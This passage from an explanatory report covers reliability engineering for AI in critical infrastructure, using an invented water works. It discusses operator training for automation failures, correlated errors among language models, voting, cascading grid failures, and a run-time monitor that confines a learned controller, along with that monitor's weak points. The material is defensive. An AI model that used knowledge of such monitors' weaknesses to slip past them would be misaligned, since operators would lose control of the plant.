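| First missed fault | 80% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
| Second missed fault | 22% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
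| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

The warning alone did little to prepare students for the first missed fault. By the second, the two groups were almost equal, probably because the warned group had learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. Training was useful because it let people learn this where a mistake would do no harm.

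Training with missed faults did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. 74 percent of them accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who accepted it had not checked all the relevant readings, but about a fifth had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong. Drills should therefore make operators explain what the readings mean as well as look them up.

An earlier experiment by the same research group tested the opposite case. Twenty-four people used a similar aid, which gave some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each main function of the automation. At the water works, practising with a missed low-chlorine alarm would probably do little to help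 operators question a recommended dose.

In another process-control experiment, participants used an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed unexpectedly. It disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. A drill in which the AI goes offline is useful, but it prepares operators for the easier of these two failures.

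There is also evidence against relying on training of any kind. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects novices, experts and teams, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning insufficient checking of automation. The Berlin experiments are consistent with this. They show that experiencing particular failures can reduce particular errors, but many errors remained, and the participants were few and mostly or entirely inexperienced with the task. For a dangerous failure, an owner should treat training as an addition to an independent alarm or trip.

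Owners should not create this experience by making the live system fail more often. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people's behaviour more than good experiences did, which suggests that a few staged errors could make operators reject good advice too. In a simulator, the instructor can explain afterwards how often such failures really occur.

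### Practising for surprise

Airline pilots must pass checks on standard emergencies, and they often know in advance what will happen. Research has suggested that skills learned this way hold up in predictable tests but may not in an unexpected emergency.

An experiment published in 2018 tested a less predictable kind of practice. Two groups of ten airline pilots each practised 14 runs with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. The instructors told one group what would fail and had them repeat the same runs in blocks. The other group knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing.

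During practice, the second group took longer to identify the failures. All the pilots then flew an unannounced scenario in which an engine lost power and the rudder later became less effective, and they had to work out for themselves how to land. The group with varied practice understood the problem better and performed better. The groups did not differ significantly in a surprise test on an unrelated problem or in basic handling, so the benefit seems to have come from a better grasp of the practised principles.

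An owner who judged the two courses by how quickly trainees identified faults during practice would therefore have chosen the wrong one. The experiment was small, and because it tested pilots soon after they practised, it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

It supports Bainbridge's complaint about training people to follow instructions and then relying on them to think when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this complaint to the whole field, arguing that training and procedures often aim to suppress human variability even though they depend on that variability to work. Operators at the water works still need a fixed procedure for switching to the fallback, but they also need practice in deciding when to switch.

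### From a list of failures to a training programme

CISA and its partners want owners to understand the states in which an AI system can stop giving accurate results. A list of those states is a good basis for a training programme. For each one, the trainer needs to know what the operator would see, what independent evidence would reveal the fault, and what the operator should do. At the invented water works, part of the list might look like this:

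| Failure mode | What the operator sees | Independent check | Response to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor slowly reads too high | Normal chlorine and a gradually falling dose | Hand sample; chlorine used per litre | Reject the dose, switch to the fallback, keep sampling |
| Model is unreliable in a spring flood | Muddy water and a confident but unsuitable dose | Hand sample; records from past floods | Set the dose by hand and watch for changes |
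| Tank-level signal freezes | A perfectly steady level | Gauge at the tank; flow in and out | Ignore the signal and control the pumps by hand |
| Supplier's server goes down | No new recommendations | None needed | Switch to the fallback and check that it is working |

The trainer turns each row into an exercise, starting with the response. In the fallback exercise, the operator has to work out a dose. If the plant is treating 330 cubic metres of water an hour and needs 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, the operator should set the dosing pump to deliver 660 grams an hour. The trainer can then change the flow or make the river muddier, so the operator can't just memorise the answer.

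Later sessions should mix the failures, and in some sessions nothing should go wrong. The trainer should count both the good recommendations a crew rejects and the wrong ones it accepts as errors, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation.

The trainer should also measure how long each crew takes to notice a problem, confirm it and correct the dose. Suppose the dosing pump stops while a frozen signal hides the fault, and untreated water will reach the first houses in three hours. If the slowest crew needs 100 minutes, including the time for the correction to take effect, it has 80 minutes to spare. If the water would arrive in one hour, more training may not be enough, and the owner needs a separate sensor with its own alarm.

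This training doesn't require an expensive replica of the control room. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a highly realistic one. For slow faults at a water works, a program that replayed old sensor readings with errors added would probably be enough. It would have to show changes over time, because operators couldn't tell from one snapshot that a dose had been falling for weeks.

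She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. This would maintain situation awareness as well as skill, which an occasional simulator session cannot do. At the water works, the operator could take a hand sample and choose a dose before seeing the model's recommendation. The owner should repeat the drills at least once a year, and whenever the supplier changes the model or engineers replace a sensor, since either change could add failures to the list.

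### What grid and aviation standards require

PER-005-2, a binding standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, already requires grid companies to list the real-time tasks that affect the grid's reliability, design training around those tasks and verify that their staff can perform them. Companies responsible for certain critical operating limits must also provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology.

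The standard bases training on tasks rather than on failures of the automation. If a company uses a learned model to forecast overloads, trainers could cover the forecasting task thoroughly without showing operators a confident forecast that is wrong. The company could add the model's failure modes to its existing training without waiting for a new rule.

Aviation has more detailed rules on recent practice. In the United States, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but the limit for flying by instruments, which demands more thinking, is six months. The difference fits the finding that thinking skills fade faster than manual skills. US, European and international aviation bodies have also moved to require training for startle and surprise. An equivalent rule for control rooms would require unannounced failures in the simulator and more frequent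 sessions on diagnosis than on routine manual control.

### When a fault is faster than people

Takeover training is pointless for faults that develop within a few seconds, as critics of human fallback argue, because nobody can react in time. Bainbridge wrote that such faults need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought, nobody should build the plant. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* about balancing a grid's load within milliseconds or stopping an electrical failure from spreading. They would leave these tasks to automation, with safeguards in the design.

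When operators have minutes to act, training can help them gain time. An operator who has just begun investigating an alarm may need 15 minutes to understand the plant's condition, but can perform one well-practised action at once, such as reducing the load or switching to a simpler controller. Bainbridge thought preparing for such actions would require frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the plant to cover every category of failure. If the response involves more actions than a person can complete in time, automation should perform some of them.

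Automatic control can hide a developing fault for hours by compensating for it, so the failure seems sudden when the system runs out of capacity. Suppose a water main starts to leak and a controller keeps the pressure steady by gradually raising the pump speed from 60 to 100 percent over six hours. Once the pumps reach full speed, the pressure drops within minutes. An operator who watches only the pressure has those few minutes to act, but one who has learned to watch the pump speed could have several hours. Practice with gradual faults can therefore give operators more time, even though they react no faster.

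Operators also have work to do after an automatic response. Sharma and Pursiainen want people to approve high-consequence decisions such as restoring service. They note that stress and information overload impair judgement in a crisis, and they call for substantial investment in simulation-based training. After protection disconnects a power line, operators have to find out what tripped and whether the fault is still there before they reconnect it. They can rehearse that work even when the fault lasted less than a second.

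## How are single points of failure removed, and why are learned models harder to duplicate?

Nobody can train for a fault that is over within a second, so engineers must address it in the design. They look for each *single point of failure*, a component, supplier, data source or person whose failure alone would stop the whole function, and give that function another way to work. *Redundancy* means having more than one way to do a job, and *diversity* means making those ways different in kind. Two identical electric pumps provide redundancy, and replacing one with a diesel pump adds diversity.

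Redundancy works well against parts that wear out, because two pumps rarely fail at the same time. It does little against software mistakes, since every copy of a program contains the same ones. Separately built learned models can have this problem too, since the language models that researchers have compared share many of their mistakes.

### Finding the single points

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the parts. Engineers list every component, the ways it can fail, the effect on the service, and whatever would still protect the service. At the invented water works, part of the list might look like this:

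| Component | Failure mode | Effect | What still protects the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor | Reads too high | The dose falls and the low-chlorine alarm stays silent | Nothing automatic |
| Dosing pump | Stops | Untreated water leaves the plant | An alarm, but no second pump |
| One of the main pumps | Seizes | Less water reaches the tank | The other main pumps |
| Supplier's server | Goes down | No new recommendations | The fallback |

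The sensor and the dosing pump are both single points of failure.

FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two failures combine. A *fault tree* starts from a harmful event, such as under-chlorinated water reaching the town, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. At an AND gate, all the listed failures must happen, while at an OR gate any one is enough. Analysts multiply the probabilities of independent failures at an AND gate and, if the failures are rare, add them at an OR gate.

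Suppose the model sets too low a dose on 1 night in 1,000, and the alarm would miss a low dose on 1 night in 1,000. An AND gate multiplies these rates, giving one bad night in a million if the failures are independent. But if the same fouled sensor causes both failures, the rate is 1 in 1,000. An analyst who traces both branches of the fault tree down to the sensor will find that it can cause the harm alone. The smallest combinations of failures that can cause the harm are called minimal cut sets, and a cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

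Nuclear regulators apply the *single-failure criterion*, a pass-or-fail rule that a safety system must still do its job after any one component fails. US rules treat several failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure, so the designer can't rely on a second cooling pump that the same burst pipe would flood.

Airliners must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) translates this into about a 10 percent chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have one such failure in 30 years. Boeing had classified a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the rule against single failures did not stop Boeing from using only one sensor.

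The criterion doesn't depend on how likely each failure is. Two unreliable channels can meet it when a single, extremely reliable component can't, so designers also need to calculate failure probabilities.

### Two-out-of-three voting

Suppose the water works has three channels, each with its own sensor and logic, for stopping the main pumps if their intake runs dry. The pumps stop when at least two channels signal a stop, so one faulty channel can't block a necessary stop or cause an unnecessary one. With only two channels, a disagreement would show that one was wrong but not which.

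If each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000 (p = 0.001) and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together with probability p², or 1 in a million. There are three pairs, so the system fails with probability about 3p², or 3 in a million. The exact formula, 3p² − 2p³, corrects for counting triple failures more than once.

Engineers allow for common causes, such as a bad batch of sensors, with β, the share of each channel's failures that affects all the channels at once. The system's probability of failure is then about 3((1 − β)p)² + βp. With β = 0.1, that is 0.0000024 + 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000, which is about 34 times the estimate without common causes.

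| Arrangement | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 |
| Three channels, β = 10% | 102 |
| Three channels, β = 1% | 13 |
| Three channels, β = 0.3% | 6 |
| Three channels, no common causes | 3 |

When β is 10 percent, nearly all the remaining failures come from common causes, and a fourth or fifth channel would not prevent them. Voting therefore makes the system at most about ten times more reliable than a single channel. Engineers can estimate β for valves and relays from decades of failure records, but no comparable record exists for learned models in control rooms.

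The calculation is of little use without a value for β. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three programs that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that the voting system fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. If nobody knows how their failures are related, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

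### Programs that failed together

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million cases.

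The programs were good individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had made similar mistakes without sharing work. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both universities.

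The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He and his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA project with six programs, they had found few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults was a mistake, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA project had tested for independence. A NASA project with 20 programs had tested for it and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less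 room to differ.

Knight and Leveson make the stronger case about independence, because their critics offered no statistical test supporting it. The objection that students are not professionals is reasonable, but it applies to the critics' own experiments too. Knight and Leveson also did not claim that voting was useless. In their data, voting in groups of three reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004, about a seventeenfold improvement. However, this was nearly 40 times the rate of about 0.000001 expected from the individual programs' failure counts if they had failed independently.

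Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and test programs by themselves. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

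Some of those programs came from the same model working in different languages, which could explain part of the overlap. But Shape of Code also counted joint failures within each language, where every program came from a different model. The Rust programs had 424 joint failures, compared with about 6 expected. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, as Ron and colleagues found, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three.

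### Do learned models make the same mistakes?

The coding agents are learned models, but the programs they wrote follow fixed rules. Duplicating a learned model means running several models on the same input and comparing their answers. Most of the published evidence for this method comes from language models answering questions, a very different task from controlling a plant.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong on the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On the second set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option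 87 percent of the time on average.

Matching wrong answers are particularly harmful to voting, because two models that give the same wrong answer outvote a correct third and the system reports a majority. When the two are wrong in different ways, the disagreement can warn the operator or trigger the fallback.

In the Colombian test, a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting didn't always select it. Some of the shortfall may have come from weak models outvoting better ones, so this isn't a fair test of voting among three equally good models.

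Even a large group of models can fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models were wrong together predicted only 2.3 percent. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, but it suggests that comparing models two at a time can make a large group look safer than it is.

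Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. If N estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between small models making rough estimates, so 30 estimates were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. An owner that averaged several demand forecasts with errors this correlated would gain little from the third forecast onwards.

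Suppliers can describe these results in a flattering way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. Three channels with a β of 10 percent score 90 percent on this measure, because voting cuts failures from 1,000 per million to 102, compared with 3 if failures were independent. The channels still fail 34 times as often as independent ones would, so for protection equipment the owner should ask for the remaining failure rate.

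None of these results gives a value of β for a plant. Small models that read vibration or temperature might be more diverse than language models if they use different measurements, or less diverse if they learn from the same few recorded breakdowns.

### Why their errors overlap

Shared training data is the most obvious cause. Language models learn from much of the same public text, including its mistakes and omissions. Two suppliers to a plant would probably train their models on the same records from its historian. If a sensor gave wrong readings for a year, both models would learn from them. If the records included no spring flood, neither model would learn how to handle one.

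Models can also share a base model, which is a large trained model that companies adapt for particular uses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models that started from the same base and differed only in the random numbers used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Retraining the same base with new random numbers therefore produces a poor backup.

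Models from the same supplier also tend to make more similar errors, although the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that the errors of two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often in the comparison of 349 models and 2.2 points more often in the comparison of 71. In the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Changing supplier may therefore help somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee different errors. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

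Some of this similarity may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, good models will appear to make the same mistake, as *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* acknowledges for its own data.

Models can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Strigini explain this for conventional programs, and the same applies to learned models. Suppose 1 percent of readings come from spring floods, and each of three models is independently wrong on 10 percent of those and never wrong on the rest. Each model then has an overall error rate of 1 in 1,000. During floods, at least two of the three are wrong 2.8 percent of the time, so the vote fails on 280 readings per million, compared with 3 per million under the simple formula.

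### What testing can establish

An owner can check whether two models' errors overlap by running both on the same cases. If each is wrong on 40 of 2,000 cases, independent errors would coincide less than once on average, so 15 joint errors would show that their errors are not independent. Finding none would not prove that the models are independent enough for a safety-critical job.

Butler and Finelli illustrate the problem with programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate more than 300-fold.

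Testing the complete system takes even longer if the target is a very low failure rate. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To rule out a rate above 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 percent confidence, the test must last long enough that a system with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving it. That requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to about 34 years.

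Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. For example, a year without failure justifies only even odds of a second. Stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as experience with very similar systems.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, raising the average time between failures from 289 to 1,054 time units took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

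Testing can verify less demanding targets. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which sixty similar water works could collect in three weeks. But the results would apply only to conditions like those in the test, so three weeks in August would not cover a spring flood. The test would also have to start again if the supplier retrained the model.

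Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The usefulness of these tests then depends on how far engineers can trust the simulator and the program that checks the results. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter, from a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor to 10⁻⁹ for a proposed new design.

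Engineers disagree about what to do when testing can't confirm such a figure. Some think it is misleading to attach probabilities to design faults and would rely on better engineering practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people still need some way to judge how well those practices work, and that a calculation showing weak grounds for confidence is useful. Their position is more convincing, because an owner who deploys the system accepts a risk whether or not anyone has estimated it.

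### Confining the model with a monitor

*Design for Validation* proposes avoiding the problem by designing systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. For a learned model, engineers can do this by letting it control the plant only within limits that much simpler equipment enforces. They call this run-time assurance, or a Simplex architecture.

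Suppose the owner of the water works wants the model to control the pumps and the chlorine dose directly at night. Engineers begin with the conditions the plant must avoid. The tank can hold 3,000 cubic metres, and the owner decides it must never contain less than 600. The fallback doses 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the engineers decide the model may not dose less than 1.6.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the plant reaches a limit. With the pumps off at peak demand, the tank loses 600 cubic metres an hour. If the monitor checks every ten minutes, the level can fall by 100 cubic metres between checks. Starting the pumps on the fallback takes 20 minutes, during which the tank loses another 200, and the level gauge may be wrong by 50. To keep the tank from falling below its limit of 600 cubic metres, the monitor should therefore switch at 950.

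The monitor is a few lines of fixed rules that compare the tank level and the model's proposed dose with these limits. Because it is small, engineers can test every branch and may be able to prove mathematically that it follows its specification. They don't have to understand the model or predict how it will fail.

When a limit is reached, the switch disconnects the model and connects the fallback, which starts from the current pump speed to avoid a sudden jump in pressure. The model stays disconnected until an operator has found the cause and taken a hand sample, because otherwise the plant could keep alternating between the model and the fallback.

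With the fouled chlorine sensor, the model would still lower the dose night after night. Once it proposed less than 1.6 milligrams per litre, the monitor would return the dose to 2. The monitor works even when the sensor is wrong, because it checks the proposed dose rather than the sensor reading.

This arrangement also makes testing practical. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses 1 dangerous command in 10,000, and the fallback fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is 0.001 × (0.0001 + 0.001) per hour, or about one failure in a century. Testers need about 3,000 failure-free trials to show that the fallback meets its figure, and about 30,000 in a simulator for the monitor. About 90% of the remaining risk comes from the fallback, so the owner should improve the fallback before paying for a better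 monitor.

### Weak points of the design

The monitor can work perfectly and still enforce the wrong rule. A dose of 1.6 milligrams may be adequate for a clear river and too low for a muddy one. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof shows only that a program matches its written description, so it wouldn't reveal this kind of error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same problem for groups of models that check software, since any number of checkers can share a mistake in the specification. People who know the river should therefore review the limits separately from the people who program them.

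A monitor with limits that are too narrow will often disconnect a healthy model, and each switch creates another chance for the fallback to fail, so a stricter monitor isn't always safer. A learned model that monitors another learned model could be more flexible, but it would bring back the problem of shared errors.

The switch is a new single point of failure, since both the model and the fallback act through it. It may also sit unused for years with a fault that nobody notices. If a switch develops such a fault once in 100 years on average and staff test it once a year, it will be faulty about 0.5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.04 percent. The test has to move the real switch and run the real fallback, because a status light may show only that the switch has power.

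If the monitor and the model share a sensor, a single fault can make both fail. If the gauge in the tank sticks at 2,000 cubic metres, both will register enough water even as the level falls. The monitor needs its own gauge, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank if the model uses an ultrasonic one at the top. The monitor can also compare the level with the measured flow in and out.

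The hardest case is a service that can't safely be shut off. Knight and Leveson describe two easier cases, in which systems compared the outputs of two programs. In railway signalling around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. In the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the system, and the crew could continue and land using backup procedures. Detecting a disagreement was enough in both cases because the equipment or the crew had a safe response that didn't require knowing which program was right.

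A water works or a power grid has to keep supplying customers after the model is disconnected, so its fallback has to run for as long as the repair takes. If the repair takes two days, a fallback that lasts four hours only postpones the emergency. The fallback needs its own power, sensors and trained staff, and it needs a backup if the service can't continue when the fallback fails. It can be less efficient than the model. For example, dosing chlorine in fixed proportion to flow may waste some of it for a week.

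### Dependencies outside the plant

An owner who buys models from two suppliers may still have one point of failure, because the suppliers may rely on the same companies. Many AI services run in a *cloud region*, a group of data centres that a cloud company operates in one area. Listing everything each model needs can reveal the overlap:

| What the model needs | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
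| Base model | Vendor X | Vendor X |
| Computing | Cloud region 1 | Cloud region 1 |
| Plant data | Owner's historian | Owner's historian |
| Connection | One fibre cable | The same cable |
| Staff login | Cloud company's service | The same service |

The owner has two contracts, but any of these five shared items could stop or mislead both models. Moving supplier B to another region would protect against a power failure in region 1, but it would not help if vendor X sent a faulty update to both regions or if the login service failed everywhere.

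Some links between models are hard to find from outside. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An owner should therefore ask suppliers to disclose the base model, cloud region and any subcontractors, and should also compare the models' errors directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence again whenever a model is updated, since two models that differ this year may share a base model next year.

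Owners can keep a bad update from reaching every channel at once by updating one channel and waiting before they update the next. They can test the fallback by unplugging the plant's outside connection during a planned exercise. If the operator then can't log in, or the fallback fetches its dosing table from the cloud, the owners have found a single point of failure while the model is still available.

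## How is the spread of a failure analysed before it happens?

Grid engineers study *cascading failure*, in which one failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail in turn. An owner can disconnect a water works from its supplier for a morning to see what stops, but nobody can switch off a country's main power lines as a test, so grid engineers rely on simulations and records of past outages. Records from real grids support some of their methods fairly well. The methods for tracing how mistakes spread between people and machine-learning models are newer and have much less evidence behind them.

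### How one failure causes the next

Electricity divides among all the available paths, so when a line fails, its load immediately shifts to other lines. Suppose three similar lines each carry 300 megawatts (MW) into a city, and each can safely carry 400. If one fails, the other two carry 450 each and start to overheat.

Protective devices can then spread the failure while working as designed. Protection disconnects one overloaded line before heat damages it. The last line must then carry 900 MW, so its protection disconnects it too, and the city loses power.

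Losing control or communications makes a cascade harder to stop. A substation that loses its data link may keep running, but operators can no longer see an overload there or reduce the load remotely.

Failures also pass between sectors. Water pumps and telephone networks need electricity, and the crews who repair power lines need telephones. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and information technology as frequent "escalation hubs" for this reason. Backup power prevents a power failure from spreading to other sectors only if it lasts until the repair is finished.

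### Why grids plan for one loss at a time

The basic defence of a power grid is the *N-1 rule*, which requires that if any one of the grid's N elements, such as a line, transformer or generator, goes out of service, the rest keep working within their limits. It resembles the single-failure criterion for nuclear safety systems. Engineers test for this by removing each element in turn from a computer model and recalculating the flows. The three lines into the city fail the test when each carries 300 MW, but pass at 260 MW, because if one failed the other two would then carry 390 MW each.

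After a real loss, the grid may be unable to survive another. Operators then have to rearrange it, for example by starting a generator inside the city, until it passes the test again.

Extending the rule to two or three simultaneous losses quickly becomes impractical. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single losses, but 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. At a hundredth of a second per case, a computer would check the single losses in under two minutes, the pairs in nearly six days and the triples in about 53 years. The spare capacity would also be expensive. For the city to keep its power after losing any two of its three lines, each line could normally carry only 133 MW, about half of what the N-1 rule allows.

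The largest blackouts involve hundreds of dependent events, and *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) concludes that methods that rely on listing every possibility must fail. Engineers therefore choose which combinations of losses to study. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) used outage records to guide that choice and found that bad weather significantly increases outage rates and interacts with cascading. It is therefore more important to test the loss of two lines in the path of the same storm than the loss of two lines picked at random.

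Argonne National Laboratory has built a set of AI agents called GridMind. One agent uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes and look for equipment that could fail and ways the outages might spread. Language models coordinate the tasks, but established simulation tools produce the numbers, so errors in those tools would carry over into GridMind's results.

### Counting how outages multiply

A *branching model* ignores which lines fail and counts how many. It treats each outage as a parent that causes a random number of further outages, with an average of λ. One initial outage causes λ more on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the cascade eventually dies out, and the expected total is

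1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The expected total is 2 at λ = 0.5, 10 at λ = 0.9 and 20 at λ = 0.95. A grid that runs closer and closer to its limits may therefore show little change at first and then become much more dangerous.

Dobson, Carreras and Newman proposed this approach for heavily loaded networks in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (2004). Dobson and Carreras later applied it to 8,864 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute marked a new stage. This gave 5,227 cascades, most of them very short.

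| Stage of the cascade | Outages, all cascades together | Outages per outage in the previous stage (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6,254 | – |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

After the fourth stage, λ levelled off at roughly 0.75, although the later figures are noisy because few cascades lasted that long. The average over all stages was 0.29, which would imply that one outage leads to a total of about 1.4, including itself. That average understates the danger once a cascade is under way, because the expected total rises to four when λ is 0.75.

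The rise in λ has at least two possible explanations. Each outage may weaken the grid and make the next more likely. Or the cascades that reach a fourth stage may mostly be those that began in a storm or on a day of heavy demand, when λ was high from the start. The counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

Dobson and Carreras found that reducing λ in the early stages does most to prevent long cascades. Lowering the first λ from 0.18 to 0.08 would cut the expected number of outages in every later stage by more than half, while an equal reduction in the fourth, from 0.68 to 0.58, would cut later outages by only 15 percent. The calculation doesn't show which reduction would be cheaper or easier to achieve.

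The model closely reproduced how often cascades of each size occurred in the utility's records. This is better support than most cascade models have, but λ came from the same ten years of data, so the match did not test the model's predictions. A stricter test would be to estimate λ from the first half of such a record and use it to predict the second half. The earlier *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) used nine years of outages from a system of about 200 lines.

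Even a well-tested branching model can't predict which line will fail next. It also counts line outages rather than customers without power, and most of the short cascades in the data caused no blackout. Dobson (2019), in *Opportunities and challenges for probabilistic models of cascading line outages*, plotted blackouts in western North America from 1984 to 2006 and found that the chance of exceeding a given size was roughly inversely proportional to that size. A blackout of at least 10,000 MW was about a tenth as likely as one of at least 1,000 MW. Large blackouts are rare, so there are fewer records of them to learn from, but Dobson concludes that they carry more risk than medium-sized ones.

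### Two networks that need each other

A power grid needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues analysed this kind of mutual dependence mathematically in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). Their approach became influential, and *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) traces the motivation for it to the Italian blackout of 2003.

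The model has two networks, each made of randomly linked nodes. Each node depends on one partner in the other network, and when a node fails, its partner fails too. Any node that loses its connection to the main group in its own network also stops working, which disables its partner. Failures pass back and forth between the networks until no more nodes fail.

A random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected group until about 75 percent of its nodes have failed. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse when about 39 percent have failed. The single network shrinks gradually, but the pair collapses suddenly, from about 31 percent of nodes still working just before the threshold to almost none just after it.

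A single network withstands random failures better if it has a few highly connected hubs. In the coupled model, hubs make the networks more fragile, because a hub can depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

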